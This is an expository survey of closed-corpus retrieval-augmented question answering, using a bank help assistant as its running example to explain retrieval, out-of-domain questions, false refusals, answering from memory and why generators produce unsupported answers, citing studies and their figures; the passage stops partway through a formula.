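# Out-of-domain questions in closed-corpus question answering: recognising that the corpus holds no answer, and declining

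## How a closed-corpus system answers, and where it can decline

Closed-corpus question answering means answering questions only from a fixed set of documents, the corpus. The system usually contains a large language model, which learned many facts in training, but it must base every answer on the documents rather than on those facts. Companies use such systems for customer help, with their own pages on products and procedures as the corpus.

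A bank's help assistant that may answer only from the bank's help pages will also get questions that those pages do not cover. A customer who asks how to earn the advertised savings rate, which a page explains, is asking an in-domain question. Asking the amount of a fee that the pages mention without giving the amount is a partially related question, and asking how long to boil an egg is a fully out-of-domain question. The assistant should decline the last two, which means saying that the help pages give no answer. If it states an amount for the fee anyway, the answer is unsupported, even if the amount happens to be right. The opposite mistake, declining a question that the pages do answer, is called a false refusal.

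*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model for bank assistants that is now in use at more than 40 financial institutions. Its opening example is a customer who asks about penalties for paying off a mortgage early, where an invented answer exposes the bank to regulatory and financial risk.

The instructions for a closed-corpus system sometimes also allow outside knowledge. *Banking Done Right* (2025) prints the instructions that a retail bank gives its model for common questions. One line forbids any information that the bank's text does not explicitly contain. A later line tells the model to handle general banking enquiries from "common financial knowledge", which allows it to use parametric knowledge (what it learned in training). A designer has to decide which line takes precedence before anyone can say whether a given answer is an error.

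### From the help pages to an answer

Most closed-corpus systems use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever finds passages in the corpus that resemble the question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design to combine a model's parametric memory with a searchable store of external text.

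*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) divides the work into an offline phase, which prepares the corpus, and an online phase, which handles each question. In the offline phase, before any customer arrives, a program cuts the documents into passages, or chunks. Katerenchuk and colleagues cut financial reports into passages of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Help pages may need less cutting. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built the knowledge base of an imaginary bank to test customer-service assistants. Its 698 documents average 279 tokens each, about 195,000 in all.

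A corpus of that size fits whole into the prompt of some models, but there is some reason to keep retrieval anyway. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 completed about 12% of tasks with the whole knowledge base in the prompt and 23 to 25% when it searched for documents. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally badly either way. The evidence is limited, because newer models have replaced both and the tasks involved changing accounts as well as answering questions.

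Where documents are cut can cause false refusals, in which the system declines a question that the corpus answers. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of the kind common in industry and catalogued its errors. In one case, the cut removed the sentence stating that a travel firm had introduced an online booking platform but kept the sentences praising the platform. When asked which platform the firm had introduced, the system replied that the text did not specify one.

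Next, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (hundreds of them or more) chosen so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a customer asks "How can I earn 2.5% on my savings?", the same model turns the question into an embedding too, and the retriever compares it with those of the passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

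Here q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the list's squared numbers. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose each embedding had only three numbers, with (2, 2, 1) for the question and (6, 3, 2) for the passage about the savings rate. The products add up to 12 + 6 + 2 = 20, the lengths are 3 and 7, and the similarity is 20/21, or about 0.95. The table adds two more passages and a second question, all with invented numbers.

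| Passage | Embedding | "How can I earn 2.5% on my savings?" (2, 2, 1) | "How much is the fee for a seventh withdrawal?" (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The savings account pays 2.5% on balances over $5,000 | (6, 3, 2) | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Customers may make six withdrawals a month before fees apply | (2, 3, 6) | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| How to replace a lost card | (2, −2, 1) | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The two savings passages paraphrase a worked example in one of Katerenchuk and colleagues' prompts. The passage on withdrawals scores 0.95 against the question about the fee but does not give the amount. The rate passage gets the same score against the question it answers. This kind of similarity reflects what a text is about, and a text can be on the right topic without containing the fact the customer wants.

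The retriever then passes on the few passages with the highest scores. Katerenchuk and colleagues give the generator five per test question, and Shi and colleagues give it ten per search. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes 32 candidates by cosine similarity and 32 by BM25, a score based on shared words, and merges them into a final eight. Some pipelines, including the one Leung and colleagues built, add a reranker, a second model that reassesses the candidates against the question and reorders them.

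Any ranking method puts some passage first. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, point out that a retriever returns the best-ranked passages for every question, so the generator always receives something. Unless the designer adds a minimum score, the generator will receive the question about the egg along with five passages of banking text.

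Finally, the system assembles the prompt from numbered passages, instructions and the customer's question. The instructions in *FinRAG-12B* tell the model to use only the sources, to cite at least one of them, and to reply "I don't know" if none is relevant. For the savings question, the generator writes that the customer can earn 2.5% by keeping more than $5,000 in the account, and cites the rate passage.

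### From one paragraph to a whole corpus

Researchers first studied unanswerable questions in reading comprehension, where the system is given the passage with the question and doesn't have to search. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing set of answerable ones. Crowdworkers wrote each question to fit the paragraph's topic and made sure the paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. The systems declined when their estimated probability of "no answer" passed a threshold. The best reached an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, with credit for declining rightly) of 66.3, against 89.5 for humans and 48.9 for a system that always declines. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) reports that several models had overtaken the human score by January 2021, but its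 own tests showed that this success depended partly on the short passage. A leading model judged correctly whether a question had an answer in 94% of cases on SQuAD 2.0, where each question comes with a single paragraph. On two sets of questions from people who wanted to know the answer, with documents of dozens of paragraphs or more, the figures were about 82% and 79%. Length explains only part of the difference, because these questions were also vaguer than the crowdworkers' and the figures came from different models. Retrieving from a whole corpus made the judgment harder still. If a system retrieves five passages and none contains the answer, either the corpus lacks it or the retriever missed it, so those passages alone don't justify the reply "the help pages do not say", which is a claim about every page in the index.

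### Four points at which the system can decline

A RAG system can decline before retrieval, after retrieval, during generation, or after the answer is finished. At each point it has different evidence available and can make different mistakes.

A check that runs before retrieval can use only the question and whatever general description of the corpus the designer prepared. The pipeline in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* begins with such a check, which classifies the domain of each query. Another method measures how far the question's embedding lies from the corpus. These checks can stop the question about the egg before the system does any further work on it, but they are poorly suited to stopping the one about the withdrawal fee, which sounds like something the help pages would cover.

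A check that runs after retrieval can use the question, the top passages and their scores to test whether those passages are sufficient context, meaning enough for a definite answer. It has no access to passages that the retriever or reranker left out. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about court records, in which a user asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The retriever found the passage that gave one defendant eight years, but the reranker placed it too low to pass on, and the generator reported that the context did not mention that sentence. Even a perfect check would have found the remaining passages insufficient.

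One remedy is to search again. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the model writes its own search queries, with no limit on the number of searches. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 8.7 searches per task and GPT-5.2 averaged 18.5. After each search, the model chooses between answering, declining and searching again. Shi and colleagues say that many real systems allow only one search or a few.

While writing the answer, the generator can draw on both the same passages and its parametric knowledge, and the text may not show which parts came from which. At this point the system can decline in part, by answering what the passages support and saying what they leave out. It can also ask the customer for clarification, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends as an alternative to abstaining when evidence is thin. The wording of the instruction matters. A rule to say "I don't know" when no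 source is relevant does not clearly cover the withdrawal fee, because the passage on withdrawals is relevant but does not give the amount. Leung and colleagues give an example of a generator making an error with such material. Their system was asked how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. It had passages about 2018 that did not mention fundraising, and it answered that the company had raised nothing.

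Only a check on the finished answer can compare its claims with the passages. It could catch the statement that the company raised nothing, since no passage supports it. The check cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed. The customer also has to wait while it runs, unless the system shows the answer first and withdraws it if the check fails.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, sorts the methods that work at answering time into three groups, by whether they act on the input, during generation or on the output. For a RAG system, it helps to split the input group into methods that act before retrieval and methods that act after it, because a question alone provides very different evidence from a question with five passages.

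### No answer in the corpus, or no permission to give one

An assistant may also decline a question because answering would do harm or break a rule. Wen and colleagues treat this and declining for lack of an answer as one behaviour. Their formal framework scores whether a request is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether request and response accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is zero. This suits a general chatbot, but in a closed-corpus assistant it is more useful to separate the reasons, because the documents determine whether there is an answer, while policy determines whether the bank may give it.

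Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, set the two questions at right angles:

| | Policy allows an answer | Policy restricts an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus supports an answer | Answer from the corpus | Refuse on grounds of policy |
| The corpus does not support an answer | Decline or redirect | Decline, and flag the request if desired |

At the bank, a question about the savings rate belongs in the top left cell, one about the withdrawal fee in the bottom left, and a request for help forging a payslip in the bottom right. A bank's corpus can also fill the top right cell. The knowledge base that Shi and colleagues built contains internal procedures for verifying identity alongside the customer pages, and a fraudster would find those procedures useful. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call the whole bottom row "out-of-domain", so their term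 covers partially related questions as well as unrelated ones, such as questions about eggs.

They used messages from an attack by users of the forum 4chan on a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines, and found on inspection that the corpus could answer some of these hostile messages. They therefore labelled a sample of 201 by hand for corpus support alone. In customer service, polite questions that the corpus cannot answer are more common, and a filter for toxic content would not stop one about a withdrawal fee.

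Inside a language model, abstaining for missing knowledge and abstaining for harm are less cleanly separated. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, took pairs of questions that differed only in the phrase that called for abstention, such as a real name against a fictional one or a harmless act against a harmful one. For each reason to abstain, they averaged the model's internal activations separately for the two sides of 64 pairs and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction that they could add to the activations to make the model abstain more, or subtract to make it abstain less. The directions for missing knowledge and for harm overlapped slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.19 where each worked best. One model had answered that it did not recall a made-up film character, but after the researchers subtracted the harm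 direction, it named an invented actress in the role.

Itai and colleagues warn that trying to reduce needless abstention could therefore weaken a model's safety behaviour. They tested two small models, of three and four billion parameters, on questions without retrieved passages, so their figures can't be taken as a forecast for a bank's assistant. The findings still give the assistant's builder a reason to record the kind of each refusal, and to retest refusals of harmful requests after any change meant to make the assistant decline less often.

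## Sorting questions by what the corpus supports

When policy allows an answer, the right response depends on what the help pages contain. A question about replacing a lost card is in-domain because a page explains how to do it. A question about next March's mortgage rate is partially related because the pages list only today's rates. A question about the boiling point of nitrogen is fully out-of-domain.

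Mohammadian and Nemati, in *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG*, used the same three kinds of question to test a system that answered from the seven Harry Potter novels. They asked 100 in-domain questions, 50 out-of-domain questions on subjects such as geography and science, and 25 questions they call "adjacent", about the films, the actors and the production. For example, a question about who directed the first film is about Harry Potter, but the novels don't contain the answer.

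A question's category can change when the corpus changes. If the bank publishes a page with next March's rate, the question about that rate becomes in-domain that day. The distinction between in-domain questions and all others matters most, because it determines whether the assistant answers or declines. Partially related and fully out-of-domain questions differ by degree. A question about the central bank's interest rate could be classed as either, and a mistake there matters little because the assistant declines in both cases.

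### Partially related questions

Partially related questions include on-topic questions whose answer is not in the corpus, multi-part questions that the corpus only partly covers, and questions that rest on a false premise or are too vague to answer. These call for different responses, which the table lists alongside those for the other two kinds of question.

| Question | What the help pages contain | Right response |
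|---|---|---|
| How do I replace a lost card? | The full procedure | Answer, citing the page |
| What will the mortgage rate be next March? | Today's rates only | Decline, and offer today's rates as today's |
| How do I replace a lost card, and how long does delivery to Peru take? | The procedure, but no delivery times abroad | Answer the first part and say that the pages do not give the second |
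| How do I avoid the monthly fee on this account? | A statement that the account has no monthly fee | Correct the premise, citing the page |
| What does the new travel card cost to use abroad? | No mention of a travel card | Decline, and say that the pages do not mention the card |
| What is the limit? | Separate limits for withdrawals, transfers and contactless payments | Ask which limit the customer means |
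| What is the boiling point of nitrogen? | Nothing on the subject | Decline, and say what the assistant can help with |

Sometimes the corpus lacks an answer but makes one easy to guess. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, using a corpus that stops at March 2025 and unanswerable questions about things the wiki documented later. A few of these questions had a likely answer, assuming an old rule carried over to a new item. For example, iron tools accept a certain enchantment, so new copper tools probably accept it too. The paper still counts such questions as unanswerable because the guess might be right, but nothing available to the model established it. By the same reasoning, if the bank replaces all its existing cards free of charge, the assistant should not promise free replacement of a new card.

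When a question has several parts, the danger is that a system will answer only some of them and not say that the rest are missing. Leung and colleagues asked their system what sentences two defendants had received. The retrieved passages gave the sentence for only one defendant, and the system reported it without mentioning the other. Everything in the reply was true, but the user had no sign that half the answer was missing.

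The table treats the monthly fee and the travel card differently because a page contradicts the premise about the fee, whereas no page mentions the card, which the bank may have launched yesterday. Thakur and colleagues asked models how many armor points "copper horse armor" gives, an item added to the wiki after their corpus ended. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor and did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist in the game and so would give 0 points. The true figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues call a reply like Qwen's a premise denial and count it as an error even when the denial is correct, because the model has no evidence for it. A help assistant should likewise reject a premise only when a page contradicts it.

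A vague question is a different problem, because the corpus may answer every reading of it. Leung and colleagues list ambiguity as a reason to abstain, but if the assistant asks what the customer means, the customer may reply with an in-domain question.

### Topic and answerability

Whether a question is on the corpus's topic is separate from whether the corpus answers it. The help pages answer the question about a lost card, which is on topic, but not the one about nitrogen, which is off topic. They also don't answer the question about next March's mortgage rate, even though it is about banking.

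A question can also be outside the corpus's main topic and still have an answer in it. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) simulates the internal documents of a technology company. It includes questions about informal or off-topic documents in the corpus, as well as questions the corpus can't answer. A bank's help pages might likewise include an old notice about a charity run. A customer who asks when the run starts has asked an in-domain question, and a filter that accepts only banking topics would wrongly refuse it. Such cases are probably rare in curated help pages and more common in a corpus of emails and chat messages.

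Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested how well the similarity score of the best-matching passage separates the kinds of question. They used 300 questions from SQuAD 2.0, some answerable, some unanswerable but on the topic of the corpus, and some outside the corpus altogether. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen one that the system should decline, where chance is 0.5. The score separated answerable questions well from those outside the corpus (0.97) but much less well from the on-topic unanswerable ones (0.68).

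The wording of an answer can mislead in the same way. When the largest model in that study, with 7 billion parameters, gave a substantive answer to a question labelled unanswerable, the answer matched wording in the retrieved passages 96% of the time. Text copied from the corpus can still fail to answer the question, as when an assistant is asked for next March's mortgage rate and quotes today's. Some of the model's answers may still have been right, because the SQuAD labels only cover whether a single paragraph answers the question, and another paragraph in the corpus may have held the answer.

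### A definition in terms of probability

The definitions so far rely on a person reading the pages and judging whether they answer the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, offer a formal alternative. A question is within the corpus's knowledge if some set of passages from the corpus makes a generator more likely to give the right answer than it would be without them. In symbols:

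r = max [ P(right answer | question, passages) − P(right answer | question) ]

The maximum is taken over every possible generator and every set of passages from the corpus. Strictly, it is a supremum (the least upper bound), since there may be no single best generator. An empty set of passages gives a difference of 0, so r is never negative. A question is "in-knowledge" if r is above 0 and "out-of-knowledge" if r is 0.

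Suppose there were only two generators and the corpus had only two pages. The table gives invented probabilities of a right answer to the question about the lost card.

| Generator | No passages | Page on lost cards | Page on savings rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The page on lost cards raises A's chance by 0.75 and B's by 0.37. The page on savings rates distracts both and lowers their chances by 0.05. If both pages together did no better than the card page alone, r would be 0.75 and the question would be in-knowledge. Taking the maximum over generators deals with models that have memorised the page, which might score 1.00 with or without it, a difference of 0, even though the corpus contains the answer. For the boiling point of nitrogen, no help page should improve any generator's chances, so r is 0.

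The definition is less useful for a question about next March's mortgage rate. A generator with no passages might guess the figure correctly 2% of the time. Given the page with today's rates, it might guess that the rate will stay the same and be right 10% of the time. That makes r at least 0.08, so the question counts as in-knowledge although no page answers it. Passages can improve a guess without establishing the answer, so an assistant that may state only what the pages support needs a stricter test of whether they establish it. A cutoff above 0 would exclude some guesses, but the definition gives no basis for choosing one.

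Li and colleagues say that r "cannot be computed in general", because it requires a maximum over all passages and an average over all the answers a generator might write. Even the 698 documents of Shi and colleagues' imaginary bank could form 2^698 different sets, or about 10^210. More basically, the formula needs the right answer, which is unknown when a customer asks a live question. Li and colleagues therefore use the definition only to say what they are trying to detect, and estimate it by comparing a new question's similarity scores with those of questions known to be answerable.

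### What the model knows and what the passages contain

The probability definition subtracts what a generator would have answered anyway. Another approach treats the model's parametric knowledge as a separate dimension. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) sorts questions into four quadrants by whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it, and trains the model to say "I don't know" only when neither source has the answer. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quadrants and specifies the ideal response in each. The table adds a bank question to every cell.

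| | Retrieved passages contain the answer | Retrieved passages do not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | "Known-Gold": answer (what does APR stand for, if a page explains it?) | "Known-Noisy": answer from memory (what is the boiling point of nitrogen?) |
| The model does not know the answer | "Unknown-Gold": answer from the passages (how do I replace a lost card at this bank?) | "Unknown-Noisy": say "I don't know" (what will the mortgage rate be next March?) |

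Shin and colleagues decide the row by asking the model the question several times without passages. If the share of right answers exceeds a set threshold, they count the model as knowing the answer. With a threshold of one half, for example, seven right answers out of ten is enough. They decide the column by having another model, GPT-4o, judge whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the right answer. Both tests require the right answer in advance, so they can only sort questions whose answers are already known, such as training examples, and can't be used on a customer's question.

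The row depends on the generator, so if the bank switches to a model that learned different facts, questions move between rows even though no help page has changed. The column depends on what the retriever returned, which is not always what the corpus holds. If the retriever misses the page on lost cards, that question moves to the right-hand column and the ideal response becomes "I don't know", although the question is still in-domain. A builder who wants to know whether the corpus covers a question has to check the corpus separately.

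### Whether to answer from memory

Any recent model can almost certainly give the boiling point of nitrogen, about −196 °C. Researchers disagree about whether a system in the bank assistant's position should give it.

For "Known-Noisy" questions, where retrieval has failed but the model has the answer, Shin and colleagues train the model to prefer the right answer over "I don't know", which they regard as overly conservative. For "Unknown-Noisy" questions, where retrieval has failed and the model doesn't have the answer, they train it to reject even the right answer, which could only be a lucky guess.

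Thakur and colleagues also let models use both sources. When they instead told models to answer only from the passages, using another benchmark's wording, the models declined many questions that had answers. A strict instruction can therefore cause false refusals of in-domain questions as well as prevent unsupported answers.

On the strict view, a system must decline when the corpus holds no answer, even if the model knows one. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) take this view in *Know Or Not* for chatbots that answer questions about government policy in Singapore, on subjects such as immigration, pensions and health insurance. They discourage answering from memory, even though the answer may be correct, because nobody understands where the model's parametric knowledge ends. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, add that a model may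 use memory to interpret a passage but not to supply a missing answer. In their example, a notice confirms a change of room without naming the new room, and a model that answers from memory gives the old one. A model's memory of a bank's fees and rates goes out of date in the same way.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured how often answers were correct when the corpus didn't support them. They gave three commercial RAG systems 1,000 factual questions and a corpus with one document per question. For 18 of the questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers put these 18 questions to each system three times, for a total of 162 trials. The systems answered in 74 trials, and 45 of those answers (about 61%) were correct. Across all the questions they answered, the systems were correct 97 to 98% of the time. Eighteen questions is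 a small sample, the question set consists of hard public facts, and the researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three systems. Models would do far better than 61% on easier questions, such as the boiling point of nitrogen, but customers also ask about obscure facts, and they couldn't tell from the answer alone whether it came from the documents or from the model's memory.

The case for answering from memory therefore depends on whether a model can identify which questions it can answer correctly. Shin and colleagues use the correct answers to sort their training questions, but a deployed system does not have those answers. Thakur and colleagues tested models' ability to make this judgement with questions about later additions to Minecraft. On average, 27 models working from memory alone responded that they lacked the answer only 17.1% of the time. The figure rose to 56.4%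 when the models were given five retrieved passages, although the passages did not contain the answer either.

General knowledge can do harm even when each part of it is sound. Leung and colleagues asked their system for a company's total liabilities, which the corpus did not give. The system calculated a figure itself by subtracting an acquisition, a financing round and an investment from $150 million and adding a restructuring, and reported $85 million. The bank in *Banking Done Right* lets its model use "common financial knowledge", and that permission could allow an answer like this as well as a harmless definition of compound interest.

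For a bank or a government office, the strict rule seems the better choice. The facts that customers need are specific to the institution and change often, and people will take a reply as official. Declining the nitrogen question does the customer little harm, since a search engine will answer it. Answering it would leave customers unsure which other replies rest on the help pages. If many customers ask for general definitions, the bank can add a page of them, which makes those questions in-domain and lets staff check the wording. Answering from memory suits a general assistant or a study aid, where the documents supplement what the model learned in training and a user can easily check a doubtful answer. Marking which statements came from outside the documents would still help.

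The choice also changes how a system scores. Under the scoring rule of do Rosario and colleagues, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. Any answer to the 18 uncovered questions also loses 4, even if it is true. Google's Gemini system answered in 53 of its 54 trials on these questions, and 33 of those answers were true. Under the rule of Shin and colleagues, a true answer would count as a success if the model could reliably produce the fact from memory. A published score is therefore useful to a builder only if its rule on answers from memory matches the one the assistant will follow.

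### Missing from the corpus or missed by the retriever

If a customer asks how to replace a lost card and gets the reply "I could not find that in the help pages", they can't tell whether the page doesn't exist or the retriever failed to find it. Often the system can't distinguish these cases either, because the retriever returns passages in both. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which stores copies of pages and reports a miss when a requested page is absent.

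Retrieval misses can make up a noticeable share of refusals. The test by Thakur and colleagues has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. Their retriever put the passage with the answer in its top five for 91.0% of the answerable questions and missed it for the other 63. A system that declined exactly when that passage was missing from the top five would decline 363 questions, and 63 of these refusals, about one in six, would be false. The number of false refusals would be slightly lower if other passages sometimes contained the same fact. A bank with a weaker retriever, or with fewer uncovered questions, would have a larger share of false refusals.

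The two causes need different fixes. If the corpus lacks the answer, better search will not help. The bank can write a page, or decide that the question is outside the assistant's scope and leave the refusal as it is. If the page exists, the retrieval pipeline needs fixing. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the retriever gave it a low score. A help page that names an account in its title and then uses "this account" could cause the same failure once a program splits it into passages. Leung and colleagues suggest letting neighbouring passages overlap, rewriting the question before the search, or combining embeddings with keyword search.

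A third cause of refusal is that the generator declines even though the answer is in its prompt. In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that this accounted for a third of the failures of their own company's product. Adding a page to the corpus or improving the retriever would not fix this.

To find the cause, someone has to look for the answer in the corpus without relying on the retriever, for example by running a keyword search or asking the staff who maintain the pages. If the answer is there, they should be able to tell from the system's logs whether the retriever returned the passage and whether the passage reached the prompt. *RAGExplorer* (2026) automates a similar sequence for test questions. It first deals with questions that the corpus cannot answer. For the rest, it checks whether at least 70% of the sentences that support the answer were among the candidates for reranking,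 and then whether the evidence reached the generator.

This works only for questions whose supporting sentences someone has already marked. *Re:CAP* (2026) notes that companies with private corpora typically have no such labels, and that the answers alone do not show whether the retriever or the generator failed. A bank can still check a sample of refusals by hand each month. The sample should include refusals that look correct, because the system may have declined for the wrong reason. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis cite UAEval4RAG, a benchmark of unanswerable requests on which rejections often came from failed retrieval and not from recognising that the request had no answer. A system that declines because retrieval failed may start answering the same questions once the retriever improves.

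## Why systems answer when the corpus has no answer

Suppose a customer asks what the fee is for a seventh withdrawal, and the assistant replies "$5" even though the help pages do not give the fee. Any stage of the pipeline could contribute to that answer, from how the retriever ranks passages to how the developer trained the generator.

### The retriever always returns something

A retriever returns its top passages for every question, so the generator receives banking text even when the question is about boiling an egg. In the earlier example with three invented passages, if the egg question has the embedding (−2, 2, 1), its similarity is 0.38 with the passage on withdrawals, −0.19 with the one on the savings rate and −0.78 with the one on lost cards. A retriever set to return two passages will return the ones on withdrawals and the savings rate. The prompt usually contains their text but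 not their scores, so the generator can detect that the best match was weak only from the wording.

A minimum score would exclude many such passages, but not the passage on withdrawals, which scores high even when the question is about the fee. The retriever also usually can't return a passage saying that the fee is missing, because a corpus seldom contains a description of what it leaves out.

In two of the errors that Leung and colleagues catalogued, the generator answered from loosely related text. Their corpus did not include the stock exchange on which a retailer was listed, but the reranker passed on irrelevant passages that mentioned New York, and the generator named the New York Stock Exchange. Another question asked what system a cleaning company had for safeguarding its assets and keeping its accounts accurate. The corpus had no answer, but one long passage mentioned plans to manage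 risks such as competition and new regulations, and the generator presented these plans as the safeguard.

Even in standard tests, the text in the prompt often does not settle the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, had a language model judge whether the passages for each question held enough information to answer it. In Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the 20 snippets supplied with each question were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Raising the prompt limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient context, and raising it further to 10,000 added almost nothing.

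### How passages change the rate of declining

Joren and colleagues also compared how often models declined with and without retrieved text. Newer models have since replaced all three in the table.

| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any text may raise a model's confidence and lead it to answer wrongly when it should decline. The fall in declining does not establish this by itself, because a model should decline less often once it has the answer in front of it. A chart caption in the paper links Gemini's 100% rate of declining without retrieved text to FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. It makes sense for a model to decline such questions when it has only its training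 to go on. For Gemini on FreshQA, most of the fall was an improvement. With retrieved text, 77.4% of the questions had sufficient context, so a model that declined exactly the others would have declined 22.6%, which is close to Gemini's 18.6%. Gemini correctly answered 89.1% of the questions with sufficient context and 41.2% of the rest.

The results for Mistral 7B, a smaller model, support the same conclusion. On Musique, retrieved text cut its refusals from 29.8% to 11.8%, but correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8% and wrong ones fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotPotQA, another set of questions that often need several facts, refusals rose slightly, from 7.6% to 9.2%. These totals can still hide harm, because corrected answers on some questions may offset new wrong answers on others.

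The evidence for false confidence is better where the passages lack the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the same researchers, report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Google's Gemma model answered wrongly on 10.2% of questions with no context and on 66.1% with insufficient context. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which retrieval had failed, which may be harder. In a smaller, hand-labelled set, 52 questions had insufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.4% of them wrongly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.5% and GPT-4o 15.4%.

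Models also gave many correct answers from insufficient passages. One question asked which role an actress from a certain film had played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model had to rely on its training data for the role. Joren and colleagues count such an answer as a success, and it is one for a general assistant. Under the strict rule for a bank's assistant, however, the answer is unsupported, so their counts of wrong answers understate the harm of adding passages in a closed-corpus system.

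#### Passages that come close to an answer

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, accounted for the difference in difficulty by comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without a page to read. They wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats or which disease rules out its use. Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". The pages were about the drug in the question. Some named the right disease. Others named only the family it belongs to, as when the answer is familial hyperlipidemia and the page says that the drug treats hyperlipidemia. A third group, the "silent" pages, named neither.

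The researchers compared how often models declined with a page and from memory, averaging over questions and over three models of seven to eight billion parameters. A silent page raised the rate of declining by 28.5 percentage points, and a page naming only the family raised it by 14.7. Both kinds of page therefore made these models decline more often, the reverse of what Joren and colleagues found. But the increase was about half as large when the page named the family, and the extra answers were often wrong. When the models answered from such a page, they were right 45 to 59% of the time.

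In a second experiment, the researchers took 130 questions whose page named the disease and made two versions of each page, one that replaced the disease's name with the family's name and one that deleted the sentence containing it. The models declined 17.4 percentage points less often when the page named the family. Since the question and the rest of the page stayed the same, the family name must have caused the difference. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, also showed the effect. It declined 85.6% of questions when the page named neither the disease nor the family, and 58.6% when the page named only the family.

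The listed options may have contributed, because a model that knows the family can pick a likely member from the list. When Rayeed and colleagues removed the options from 120 questions, no model gave the exact answer from a page that gave only the family. A bank's assistant has no list of options either, but help pages often narrow the possible answers in a similar way. If a customer asks for the rate on a children's account and the page gives a range of 1% to 3% for savings accounts, the generator can guess a rate in that range.

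Thakur and colleagues' results on Minecraft questions fit those for pages without the answer. The models they tested declined far more often when given five passages that lacked the answer than when given none. Text with nothing resembling an answer usually seems to make a model more likely to decline, while text with something close to an answer seems to weaken or reverse this effect. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested an extreme case on small models by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to Rayeed and colleagues' summary, prompting the models to abstain failed with these passages but not when the relevant passages were missing.

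Systems can also answer from general knowledge when a passage lacks the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how generators handle retrieved text, includes passages with part of the text missing. Most models declined appropriately, but they often invented an answer when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge could supply one.

### Training and grading that reward guesses

A model's tendency to guess also depends on its training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training produces confident errors and that the usual way of grading models then preserves them.

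In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text with the same statistics as its training text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot predict one person's from other people's. A birthday that appeared in the training text once or never is hard to recover. But in that text a date usually follows a phrase like "her birthday is", so a model that imitates the text well will produce a date even when it cannot recover the correct one.

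To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid ones and errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. They test it on an even mixture of valid statements and randomly chosen errors, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − V/E − δ

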